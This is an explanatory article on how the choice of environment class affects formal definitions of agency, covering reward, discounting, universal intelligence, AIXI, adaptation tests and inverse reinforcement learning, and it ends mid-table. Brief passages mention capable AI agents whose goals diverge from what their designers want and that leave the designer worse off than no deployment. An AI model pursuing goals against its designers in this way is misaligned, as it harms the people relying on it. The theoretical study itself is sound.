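# How the choice of environment class shapes formal definitions of agency and goal-directedness

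## What is an environment class, and why does a definition of agency need one?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) summarises the common use of "agency" in biology, philosophy and the study of complex systems as, roughly, a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. People and animals seem to have this capacity, stones seem to lack it, and thermostats and chess programs seem to fall somewhere in between. A formal definition replaces these impressions with a mathematical test. Many such tests concern what a system does, or would do, in circumstances that the definition specifies.

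An environment is a rule that takes the present situation and the system's action and gives the next situation and what the system observes of it. An environment class is a set of such rules, sometimes with a weight for each. A definition of agency needs one because whether an action leads toward a goal depends on the environment. For example, turning left could bring a visitor closer to the exit in one building and farther from it in another. Two definitions with the same wording but different environment classes can therefore disagree about the same system.

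Much of the vocabulary for formal definitions of agency comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has standard mathematical models of an environment but no standard model of an agent.

### The loop of action and observation

The system acts, the environment responds, and the system observes the response before acting again. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a formal definition of machine intelligence, illustrates this loop with a game. In each round, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins. Before they settle, the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, and the fallen coins are the observation. The reward, a number that scores how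 well the player is doing, is the money won, either a dollar or nothing.

The history is the record of all observations, actions and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that takes the history and gives the next action, or a probability for each action. "Always guess 1" is a policy that ignores the history, but a player who tallies heads and changes the guess when the coins look biased is using the history. As *Lifeworld Analysis* stresses, a policy describes only behaviour, not the process that produces it, so a printed table and a trained statistician have the same policy if they would give the same guess after every history.

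The expected value of a guess is the average of its possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Two fair coins show one head half the time, so guessing 1 earns 50 cents a round on average, while guessing 0 or 2 earns 25 cents.

Adding up rewards over time requires a decision about delay. The usual device is a discount factor, written gamma (γ), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of a reward of 0.7 with gamma at 0.95: ten steps away it counts for about 0.42, and a hundred steps away for little more than 0.004. The value of a policy is then the expected value of the discounted sum:

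V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With gamma at 0.95, the weights sum to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so always guessing 1 is worth 10 dollars and always guessing 0 is worth 5.

A policy often doesn't need the whole history. A state is a summary of the present situation that makes the rest of the past irrelevant to what comes next. For a lift in a three-storey building, the state might simply be the floor. Suppose the actions are "up" and "down", and the lift moves as instructed with probability 0.95 and otherwise stays put. If there is no floor in that direction, it always stays put. States, actions and transition probabilities of this kind form a controlled Markov process, which doesn't specify whether any floor is better than another.

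A controlled Markov process becomes a Markov decision process (MDP) when we add a reward function, such as one that gives 1 for every step the lift spends on the ground floor, and usually a discount factor. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (2022) defines an MDP this way, by adding a reward to the process. *General agents contain world models* (2025) starts from the MDP instead and defines a controlled Markov process as an MDP without a specified reward function or discount factor.

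In an MDP the system sees the state, whereas in a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, it gets only observations that depend on the state. Suppose a lift has no floor display and opens onto a lobby at the bottom and identical corridors on the two floors above. A passenger who sees a corridor cannot tell from that alone which floor it is. The history helps, since a single "up" from the lobby probably led to the first floor. Policies in a POMDP therefore generally act on histories, as *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out for agents built on language models. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats an MDP as the special case in which the observation is the state itself.

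### A world with two states

Most calculations need only a much smaller world than the lift. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "go". "Stay" always keeps the system in its current state, and "go" always moves it to the other. The system can observe which state it is in. There is no reward yet, so this is a controlled Markov process.

The simplest policies here are deterministic and depend only on the state, so each one fixes one action for A and one for B. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ such policies (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*), which makes 2² = 4 in this case. The action at A comes first in the names below.

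| Policy | Course from A | Course from B |
|---|---|---|
| stay/stay | A, A, A, A… | B, B, B, B… |
| stay/go | A, A, A, A… | B, A, A, A… |
| go/stay | A, B, B, B… | B, B, B, B… |
| go/go | A, B, A, B… | B, A, B, A… |

Even in a world this small, whether a system seems to seek a goal depends on the circumstances in which someone examines it, including its starting state. Stay/go ends up at A wherever it starts, and go/stay ends up at B, which suggests that stay/go seeks A and go/stay seeks B. But an onlooker who only ever sees the system start at A can't tell stay/go from stay/stay, because the two differ only at B and neither goes there from A.

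The table describes one environment, but others have the same states and actions. In another, "go" might work only 80 per cent of the time, or "stay" might occasionally change the state. Four probabilities specify any such environment, one for each combination of state and action, and each gives the chance that the next state is A. The class of all environments with two states and two actions is therefore a four-dimensional cube, and the environment in the table is one of its corners.

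### Three roles for an environment class

In its most familiar role, an environment class is a test set. *Universal Intelligence* reviews ten psychologists' definitions of intelligence and extracts a common core, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Its formal measure runs a policy in every environment of a very large class and adds up the results, giving simpler environments more weight. Breadth matters because a test set containing only ordinary chess would not show how well a player copes with a change in the rules. After such a change, Kasparov would still have been a formidable opponent, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer built for the game, would have been useless until engineers reworked it.

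An environment class can also consist of an observer's hypotheses about which problem a system is solving. This role goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which distinguished several ways to predict what a chess computer will do. An observer can work from the physics of its parts or from its design, meaning its program. When both are too complicated, the observer can ask which move would be most rational given the goals and rules of chess and the information the computer has. Dennett called this last strategy the intentional stance. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) later laid out its steps. The observer treats the object as a rational agent, works out the beliefs and then the desires it ought to have given its place and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of those beliefs. For example, an observer can predict that a mouse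 that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go to the cheese, without knowing anything about the mouse's brain.

Dennett acknowledged that even a lectern can be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He replied that this description gives us no new predictions, because we chose the beliefs and desires to fit behaviour we already knew. He also held that anyone can choose to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it predicts successfully is an objective fact. That success still depends on what the observer assumes, because on Dennett's account the prediction is relative to a set of goals, constraints and information. In formal terms, these are a reward function, an environment and a specification of what the system observes.

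Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the stance into a calculation. Their observer has a record of a system's inputs and outputs and two families of explanation for it. A "device" explanation maps inputs to outputs directly. An "agent" explanation names a goal and derives the outputs as the best actions for that goal in an assumed environment, with allowance for occasional errors. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

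P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)]

so if the agent family makes the record four times as probable as the device family does, the system is an agent with probability 0.8. In their experiments the system was a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The agent family contained four goals, one for each balloon, while the device family covered some 10¹⁴ deterministic rules linking the cell ahead and the last move to the next move. A triangle that kept returning to an empty corner would fit none of the four goals, however purposeful it looked. An observer with a longer list of goals might classify it differently.

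The last role of an environment class is to supply altered worlds. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In its example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses left or right, but slips on ice and moves the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for choosing left. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn of the change should switch to choosing left. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe also produces an optimal result, but it would not adapt if the pipe were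 wider. Kenton and colleagues object that the method of Orseau and colleagues uses only what a system actually does and might therefore count the rock as an agent.

We can run the same experiment in the two-state world by swapping the effects of the two actions, so that "stay" moves the system and "go" keeps it in place. The policy stay/go, which used to finish at A, now finishes at B. Something aiming for A would have to change its policy to go/stay. A fixed rule from states to actions cannot do this, so the test applies to whatever selects the rule. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence for real systems. On their definition, a policy that no longer learns after training is generally not an agent, while the training process that would have produced a different policy is.

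Whether a thermostat counts as an agent can differ across the three roles. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, treat it as a borderline case because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater that cools the room instead. The existing thermostat would behave as before, so it is not an agent, but the thermostat together with designers who would have built it differently is an agent. If the thermostat is scored on a test set, its score depends on which environments the set contains. Dennett noted that the same control mechanism, with other inputs and outputs attached, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. It might therefore do well on a class of rooms, tanks and trains, but it would do badly on a class of board games.

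### Classes that are too narrow or too broad

If every environment in a test set is a maze without loops, and a policy succeeds by reaching the exit, then "follow the left wall" always succeeds. Its path runs along one side of each corridor and back along the other, so it must reach the exit. The rule requires no map and no memory of the route, and nothing about it seems agent-like, though it is arguably goal-directed in the thin sense that it gets the walker out. Orseau and colleagues use a very similar rule as their example of a device. If the test set also includes mazes with free-standing blocks of wall, a walker that starts with a hand on one of the blocks will circle it forever. A policy that gets out of these mazes too has to do something more, such as keep track of where it has been, but both policies get a perfect score when the class contains only mazes without loops.

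Adding environments does not always sharpen the distinction. If the whole cube of two-state worlds is weighted equally and one state carries more reward than the other, a theorem of Harwood and colleagues implies that each of the four policies is the single best one in a quarter of the worlds. The proof exchanges the effects of the two actions at A, which turns any world where stay/go is best into one where go/go is best. This pairs off the two sets of worlds without changing their size. It also follows that all four policies have the same average score, so this broad test set cannot rank them. It could still separate them from a policy that used its history to learn what the actions do.

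Specifying an environment class for a definition of agency involves several choices, all of which arise in the two-state world. One is whether to allow any reward that scores A and B, or even rewards that score whole histories. Discounting sets how much a visit to A next week counts relative to a visit now. Observability determines whether the system can tell A from B. Breadth is how much of the cube the class covers, and weighting is how much each part counts.

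## How do definitions built on policies differ from those that assume reinforcement learning?

A policy is only a rule for choosing actions, so a definition of agency that uses only a policy assumes very little about the system. Other definitions borrow much of the reinforcement learning framework. In a textbook passage quoted in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Sutton and Barto describe the reinforcement learning problem as learning from interaction what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This description combines three assumptions: the system receives reward as an input, an observer scores the system by the (usually discounted) sum of its rewards, and the system learns. A definition of agency can make any one of these assumptions without the others.

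### Reward as an input, reward as a score, and learning

Two versions of the two-state world differ in their rewards. In one version, each step at A gives a reward of 1 and each step at B gives 0. The other version swaps these rewards. The system starts at A without knowing which version it is in. An observer adds up its discounted rewards, including the one for the starting state, with gamma at 0.9. The four simple policies, such as stay/go, do not depend on rewards. A fifth policy, "follow the reward", stays after a reward of 1 and moves after a reward of 0.

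| Policy | Score if A pays | Score if B pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay/stay | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| stay/go | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| go/stay | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| go/go | 5.26 | 4.74 | 5 |
| follow the reward | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

A policy that ignores rewards acts the same way in both versions, and each step is rewarded in exactly one of them, so its two scores add up to 10. Follow-the-reward has a higher total because it can use the reward to identify which version it is in. The observer can score all five policies, even though only one of them uses the reward signal.

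Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, treat reward purely as a score. Their model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The reward function and discount factor represent the designer's preferences about what happens, while the agent only implements a policy. The probabilities over possible environments express the designer's uncertainty, not the agent's. Part of that uncertainty is about the designer's own preferences, which take time and effort to write down precisely.

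This arrangement lets researchers score a system against preferences it never receives. Marklund and colleagues compare the agent's score with two reference values. The baseline value is what the designer gets if nobody deploys the agent, and the orthogonal value is what the designer gets from a very simple course of events unrelated to the designer's preferences. In their example, a 48-by-48 grid with gamma at 0.9, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that scores 3.9 therefore leaves the designer with half the value they would have had without it. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, but only slightly.

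Learning is harder to define than either use of reward. The follow-the-reward policy settles at A in one version and at B in the other, so it appears to learn where the reward is, although its rule for turning rewards into actions never changes. A training process can replace that rule with another.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition in *Universal Intelligence* uses reward both as an input and as a score, but it doesn't require the system to learn. The universal intelligence of a policy π is

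Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the class E

An environment μ gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in that environment. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much.

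The reward reaches the system as part of its percept, the information that the environment sends at each step, such as (warm, 1.0) or (cold, 0.0). Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition for every kind of system, so they needed a way to tell any system what its goal was. A built-in goal would limit each system to one task, and instructions in words would exclude anything without language, including dogs and cats. So they used rewards, as animal trainers do. The system's goal is always to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. Another way to specify a goal is to use goal-conditioned policies, which receive a description of the goal as a separate input.

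As a result, the class E contains goals as well as worlds. The two versions of the two-state world count as different environments, although "stay" and "go" have the same effects in both. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges a drawback also known from psychologists' tests on animals. A low score may mean that the subject couldn't do the task, or only that it never found out what the task was.

Legg and Hutter's V contains no discount factor. With geometric discounting, a system looks only about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 20 steps when γ is 0.95, and for any horizon some task needs a longer one. A horizon of five is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter also compare a system that earns 0.9 in every round with one that averages 0.2 during 80 rounds of exploration and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second has 36, and the second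 doesn't catch up until round 640. Which system is better depends on how much the future counts, so each value of γ would give a different definition of intelligence.

Without discounting, total reward can be infinite. If every step at A gives a reward of 1, a policy that always stays at A and one that visits A every tenth step both have infinite totals, so the sum no longer distinguishes them. Legg and Hutter therefore allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. A version of the two-state world in which A gives 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on would qualify. These rewards shrink exactly as they would with gamma at 1/2, but the discounting is now part of the environment. Other environments in E have different schedules, such as giving nothing for a thousand steps and then a single reward of 1 if the system is at A.

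The environments must also be computable, meaning that a program can calculate their probabilities. A series of coin tosses is computable even though nobody can predict each toss. Without this restriction, the class would include environments that no computer could run, and most environments in it would have too little structure for a system to learn anything.

Because E is infinite, its members cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, for the same reason that intelligence tests favour simple patterns. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same numbers and gives 58. Weighting by simplicity gives higher scores to policies that, on average, act on the simpler explanation of what has been observed. It doesn't necessarily favour easy tasks, since a complex environment is easy if it gives the maximum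 reward whatever the system does. The length of the shortest program that describes an environment also depends on the programming language, which is one reason the weights may be arbitrary.

Although the formula never mentions learning, a class this broad gives learners a large advantage. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a series of systems:

- A system that acts at random cannot exploit even the simplest regularity.
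- Deep Blue excels at chess, but chess is complex enough to carry little weight, and the machine fails almost everywhere else.
- A simple learner, which records how much reward followed each action after each observation, should beat both.
- A learner that also remembers its last two steps can succeed where the simple learner fails, for instance in an environment that pays only when an action differs from the one before.
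- A learner that plans two rewards ahead can also master a playground slide. Resting at the bottom pays a sixteenth of what sliding down would pay at the same step, and climbing pays nothing. Someone who considers only the next reward will rest forever, although a climb followed by a slide earns more than five times as much as two steps of rest.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, is at the top of the scale. It treats every environment μ in the class as a hypothesis with a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)), updates the weights as its history grows, and chooses the action with the greatest expected future reward. Because K is not computable, nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly.

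*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses this measure and says AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher weighted average, though another might do better in a particular environment. *Universal Intelligence* gives an example. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one, handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will say yes, but this questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

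The AIXI framework does not need reward as an input. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives every history of actions and observations a utility between 0 and 1, with AIXI's reward as a special case. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) develops the mathematics for a wide class of utility functions. One difficulty is that some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite number of steps, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The probabilities assigned to the next observation can therefore sum to less than 1. One interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the system dies.

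When utility is a sum of rewards, the natural way to handle death is to add nothing after it. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a dangerous action has an even chance of killing the system and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The weights of successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3. Subtracting 2 from both rewards makes the safe policy worth −1 and the dangerous one 0, which reverses their ranking. Subtracting a constant would not change the ranking if the system could not die. A general utility function has no natural value for a history that ends early, so someone must choose one. Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next, which gives the standard value again for ordinary sums of rewards.

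### The agent structure problem

Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* starts from a different question, which is whether a system that behaves like an agent probably also has the internal structure of one. Dovetail works in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. It credits Scott Garrabrant with an early statement of the problem in 2019 and John Wentworth with popularising it. Its working hypothesis is that an agent contains a world model, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to rank those results.

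Dovetail defines a policy without a reward signal or learning, because including either would assume part of the answer to what agency is. Its formalism also leaves out discounting and makes no assumption about how much of the environment the policy can observe.

The formalism couples two machines, an environment and a policy, each with its own state. The policy's state serves as its memory. At each step, the environment's state produces an observation, which the policy uses to update its memory. The memory then produces an action, and the environment changes its state in response. Single bits are enough for observations and actions. In the two-state world, 0 and 1 can stand for A and B as observations and for "stay" and "go" as actions. Stay/go then copies its input to its output and needs no memory of earlier steps.

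Dovetail imagines running every policy in every environment of a class and recording the states each environment passes through. A performance measure, perf(π, t), gives a single number for how well policy π has done by time t across the class. Because the same measure applies to the states of every environment, the environments must all share one set of states. They can differ in what the actions "stay" and "go" do, but if state A is better than state B in one environment, it is better in all of them. In universal intelligence, by contrast, the goal can vary between environments, so the policy needs a reward that indicates the goal.

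The next step is to keep only the policies whose performance reaches some threshold. These include look-up tables, which list an action for every possible sequence of observations. A large enough table can match any deterministic policy up to a given time, even though it has no agent-like structure. With two possible observations, such a table has more than a billion rows for the thirtieth step alone. A limit, n, on the length of a policy's description excludes these tables but keeps a short program that behaves the same way.

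The hope is that the remaining policies must be agents to some degree. Let struct(π) measure agent structure from 0 for none to 1 for an ideal agent, and let δ be the largest permitted shortfall from ideal performance. The theorem Dovetail would like to prove says that every remaining policy satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

where ε approaches 0 as the running time t grows and the shortfall δ shrinks. The limit n must be at least the length of an ideal agent's description, since otherwise no capable policy might remain. Such a theorem would let someone take the size, running time and performance of a machine-learning model and calculate a minimum amount of agent structure that it must contain.

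This is not yet a mathematical conjecture, because nobody has settled on definitions of struct and perf. Dovetail calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Dovetail would also welcome a disproof, which would show that a system can perform reliably across a wide range of environments without having the internal structure of an agent. It expects such systems to be less dangerous.

### What it takes to compare two policies

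Defining perf requires restoring some of what the formalism left out. Suppose we know only that A is better than B. A minimal requirement is that one policy performs worse than another if every state it produces is worse than every state the other produces. If we ignore the starting state, stay/go is always at A and go/stay is always at B, so stay/go performs better. The requirement doesn't rank go/go against either policy, because go/go alternates between A and B.

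We could instead compare the courses step by step, and prefer one policy to another if its state is never worse and sometimes better. Go/go then ranks between the other two. But stay/stay beats go/go when both start at A (A, A, A… against B, A, B…) and loses when both start at B (B, B, B… against A, B, A…), so ranking them requires deciding how much each starting point counts. The same problem arises when one policy does better in one environment and worse in another, so the environments in the class need weights too.

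An ordering of the states may not be enough either. Add a third state, C, that is better than B and worse than A. Whether remaining at C is better than alternating between A and B depends on how good C is. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, remaining at C has the higher average only if C is worth more than 1/2. The deadline t also has some of the effect of a discount factor. After 10 steps, a policy that spends its first 10 steps at A and then remains at B is ahead of one that does the reverse, but after 30 steps it is behind.

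Expected utility, the most natural candidate for perf, settles most of these questions. It gives each state a number and averages over the environments, with equal weights if the class is finite, or perhaps with weights based on the length of each environment's description if it is infinite. This is close to the formula for universal intelligence, except that the observer assigns the numbers and the policy never receives them. A policy can also score well without being a utility maximiser. Dovetail suspects that something weaker than a full utility function might be enough, though it is unclear when an ordering of states is sufficient to rank whole collections of courses. Each environment also includes the rule that turns its states into observations, so the class determines whether a policy can tell A from B, which matters when states are hidden.

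### An adaptation test for thermostats

The universal intelligence measure and Dovetail's performance measure both depend only on what happens when a given policy runs. Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test also depends on what policy the system would have had if its actions had affected the world differently.

Two thermostats each turn a heater on below 20°C and off above it. A technician built one by copying a circuit from a catalogue, without asking what it would control. A training process produced the other by trying out rules and keeping the one that held the room closest to 20°C, and that rule can no longer change. Both thermostats give the same output for every history of temperatures, so they have the same policy.

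Suppose again that the heater cools the room. Neither finished thermostat changes its rule. But if we repeat the way each was made, the training process produces the opposite rule, on above 20°C and off below it, while the technician copies the same circuit as before. So the trained thermostat together with its training process is an agent, but the copied thermostat together with the technician is not.

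Nobody could have worked this out from the thermostats' shared policy. The policy gives an output for every temperature, including those that never occur, but it doesn't specify which policy the selection process would have produced if the heater had worked differently.

To make the definition testable, Kenton and colleagues distinguish what happens on a single occasion from the mechanisms behind it. In their mouse example, the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese belong to a single occasion. The mechanisms are the slipperiness of the ice, the usual location of the cheese and the rule the mouse follows. An experimenter changes one mechanism for many trials, so that the mouse has time to adjust, and then checks whether its rule has changed. Changing something on just one occasion wouldn't work, because the mouse couldn't learn about the change.

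The result depends on which changes the experimenter makes. Suppose the experimenter reverses two mechanisms at once, so that the mouse moves opposite to its choice three times in four and the cheese is on the left nine times in ten. Choosing right is still best and still succeeds with probability 0.70, so a perfectly adaptable mouse would behave as before and look like a fixed mechanism. The experiment therefore needs a set of environments across which the best policy varies.

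Further changes can reveal what the mouse wants. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, a mouse that wants only cheese has no reason to keep adjusting to the ice, while one that likes the right-hand square for its own sake would keep adjusting. Kenton and colleagues can thus infer a goal without first choosing a reward function. But their proof that the method gives correct answers relies on strong assumptions, including that agents maximise expected utility in every situation and never switch between equally good rules without a reason.

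The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will appear to be its goal. Kenton and colleagues find a similar effect in actor-critic reinforcement learning, where a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, one aiming for accurate estimates and the other for actions with high estimates, while a coarser model contains only one.

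*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that any judgement about adaptation requires a choice of this kind. Follow-the-reward, for instance, has adapted if we look at where it settles in each version of the two-state world, but not if we look at its rule for responding to rewards, which is the same in both. The argument goes back to the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to.

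Despite this dependence, testing for adaptation has an advantage over the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares goal-based explanations of behaviour with direct ones. Kenton and colleagues point out that a goal cannot compress behaviour much when very few behaviours are possible. Two bits are enough to identify any of the four simple policies in the two-state world, so describing one through a goal saves almost nothing. But an experimenter can still change the effects of "stay" and "go" and check whether the process that selected the policy then selects a different one.

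### The missing standard model of an agent

Abel and colleagues complain that reinforcement learning has no standard model of an agent, which helps to explain why these definitions have so little in common. An MDP or a POMDP is a general model of an environment, whereas a popular learning algorithm such as Q-learning is only one way to build an agent. Abel and colleagues call this imbalance the "environment spotlight" and say that researchers treat an agent mainly as a means of solving an MDP.

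Every MDP in the standard theory has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so it is natural to think of learning as a search that can stop once it has found such a policy. Abel and colleagues consider this view narrow and would prefer to treat learning as continual adaptation.

Later work has not filled the gap. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, look for a theory of the agent in evolution and in thermodynamic accounts of the origin of life. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) offers a working definition that combines a goal, a policy, a memory and an environment. The definition excludes a robot that follows a predefined path, because nothing generates its actions at runtime in pursuit of a goal. The paper deliberately leaves open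 how policies represent histories and what it means to satisfy a goal, and it proposes a rigorous formal model as future research.

### What each kind of definition gains and loses

A definition with a reward function, a way to add up rewards and a set of weights over environments can give every policy a score and support theorems, such as the one that AIXI scores highest. But not every goal fits. According to the reward hypothesis, we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Abel and colleagues describe a 2023 analysis by Bowling and others, which found that a reward function that depends only on the state can capture a set of preferences if and only if they obey five axioms. One axiom requires that any two outcomes be comparable, so it excludes someone who sees no way to compare a walk on the beach with breakfast. Another rules out certain attitudes to risk.

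A separate problem with using reward as an input is that a system gets no credit for pursuing its own fixed goal in environments that reward something else. In the table of scores, stay/go and stay/stay have the same average, although stay/go returns to A from B and stay/stay never moves. This makes sense for a measure of general intelligence, but it is a serious defect in a test of goal-directedness, because the agents that worry Marklund and colleagues are capable ones whose goals don't match what the designer wants.

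Definitions that start from a policy alone can cover such agents, as well as systems that nobody trained. They don't have to assume that the system receives a reward or aims to maximise one. Without a utility function and weights, however, they may not determine which of two policies performs better. The adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues can be used to distinguish two systems with identical policies and to discover a goal by experiment, but it often requires access to the process that produced the system. For example, an engineer who finds a thermostat in an old building can test how it responds to a different heater, but not whether its maker would have built it differently for that heater.

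## If any reward is allowed, does every behaviour count as goal-directed?

A natural test of goal-directedness is whether a system's behaviour is the best way to pursue some goal. Orseau and colleagues use a version of this test when they work out the best moves for each of four goals and compare them with what a triangle does. Most behaviour fits none of the four goals. But if the list included every possible reward function, every behaviour might pass, and we would learn nothing about a system from the fact that it passed.

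### Rewards that explain everything

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behaviour of a system that pursues it well. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), identify "degeneracy" as the key issue, meaning that many different reward functions make the same policy optimal. The extreme case is a constant reward. Every policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. In the two-state world with a gamma of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives all four simple policies a score of 10.

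Ng and Russell suggest choosing, from all the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. If the system follows stay/go and the rewards for A and B must lie between 0 and 1, this means giving 1 for A and 0 for B. The method is useful when we already know that the system is pursuing something. It can't show that the system is doing so, because it assumes that the behaviour is optimal for some reward.

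Excluding constant rewards is not enough if a reward can depend on the whole history. Grace (2021), discussing an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function could return 1 if it does whatever it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. For any deterministic policy π, the recipe is

u(h, a) = 1 if π chooses action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

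Following π earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 when gamma is 0.9. Any departure from π loses the reward for at least one step, so every other policy earns less. This holds however strange π is, even if it is the policy in the two-state world that chooses "stay" on prime-numbered steps and "go" on all others.

The recipe needs a small change when an action can end the run. Suppose a robot's policy is to walk off a ledge at its third step. Walking off earns 1 for that step and nothing afterwards. If the robot stops at the edge, it misses that 1 but can earn rewards at later steps. To make the fall optimal, the utility has to give 0 at every step from the first departure from the policy onward.

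Policies that choose at random are an exception. A policy that tosses a coin between two actions earns the average of what they would earn, so it cannot beat the better of the two and can never be the only optimal policy, though it can tie for best.

The twitching creature's utility function doesn't represent a desire to twitch. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would protect its motors and power supply. The creature doesn't, and if it breaks down, the recipe assigns a utility of 1 to lying still from then on. We need to know what the creature does before we can write the function, so the function gives us no new predictions. Dennett made the same complaint about describing a lectern as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world.

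### What the reward can depend on

The problem changes if rewards can depend only on the state. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that adding the same constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, never affects which policies are optimal, whatever the environment. We can therefore rescale any reward that isn't constant so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. For instance, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

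With two states, this leaves only three cases: A pays 1 and B pays 0, B pays 1 and A pays 0, or the reward is constant. These are the scores with gamma at 0.9 when A pays:

| Policy | Score starting at A | Score starting at B |
|---|---|---|
| stay/go | 10 | 9 |
| stay/stay | 10 | 0 |
| go/go | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| go/stay | 1 | 0 |

Stay/go is the only policy that is optimal from both starting states when A is rewarded, and go/stay is the only one when B is rewarded instead. The other two policies are optimal from both states only if the reward is the same in both.

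The same is true for any gamma above 0. (With gamma at 0, the next state would have no weight, so every policy would be optimal.) Amin and Singh restate a theorem of Ng and Russell that a policy is optimal exactly when changing its action in a state never brings an improvement. Under go/go, leaving A is optimal only if B is at least as good a place to be, and leaving B is optimal only if A is at least as good, so A and B must be equally good. By the same reasoning, stay/stay is optimal only if A and B are equally good.

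Suppose now that the reward can depend on the action as well as the state. A reward of 1 for every "go" and 0 for every "stay" gives go/go a score of 10 from either state, while no other simple policy scores more than 1. Each of the other policies likewise gets the highest score under a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for the other action. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* notes that every policy is optimal for some reward function of this kind.

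An agent that goes back and forth could be patrolling, like a night watchman who walks between two doors. His behaviour could be optimal if the reward depends on state-action pairs, but not if it depends only on states, because then he should stay at whichever door has the higher reward.

In a model that separates a system from its environment, a utility function can score four kinds of things: environment states, observations, internal states and actions. A machine that wants many paperclips to exist cares about environment states. One that wants to see many paperclips cares about its observations, and would be equally satisfied with a photograph of them in front of its camera. Someone who wants to feel calm cares about an internal state, while a robot that wants only to twitch right now cares about an action. Many goals combine these kinds. For example, a person who wants to help others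 but refuses to lie cares about both environment states and actions.

In the two-state world, the system observes its state directly, so rewards for observations work like rewards for states. The effect of including internal states depends on what the system's memory records. In the results below for the other possibilities, a "uniquely optimal" policy is the only simple policy that is best from both starting states.

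| What the reward depends on | Simple policies that can be uniquely optimal |
|---|---|
| States only | stay/go, go/stay |
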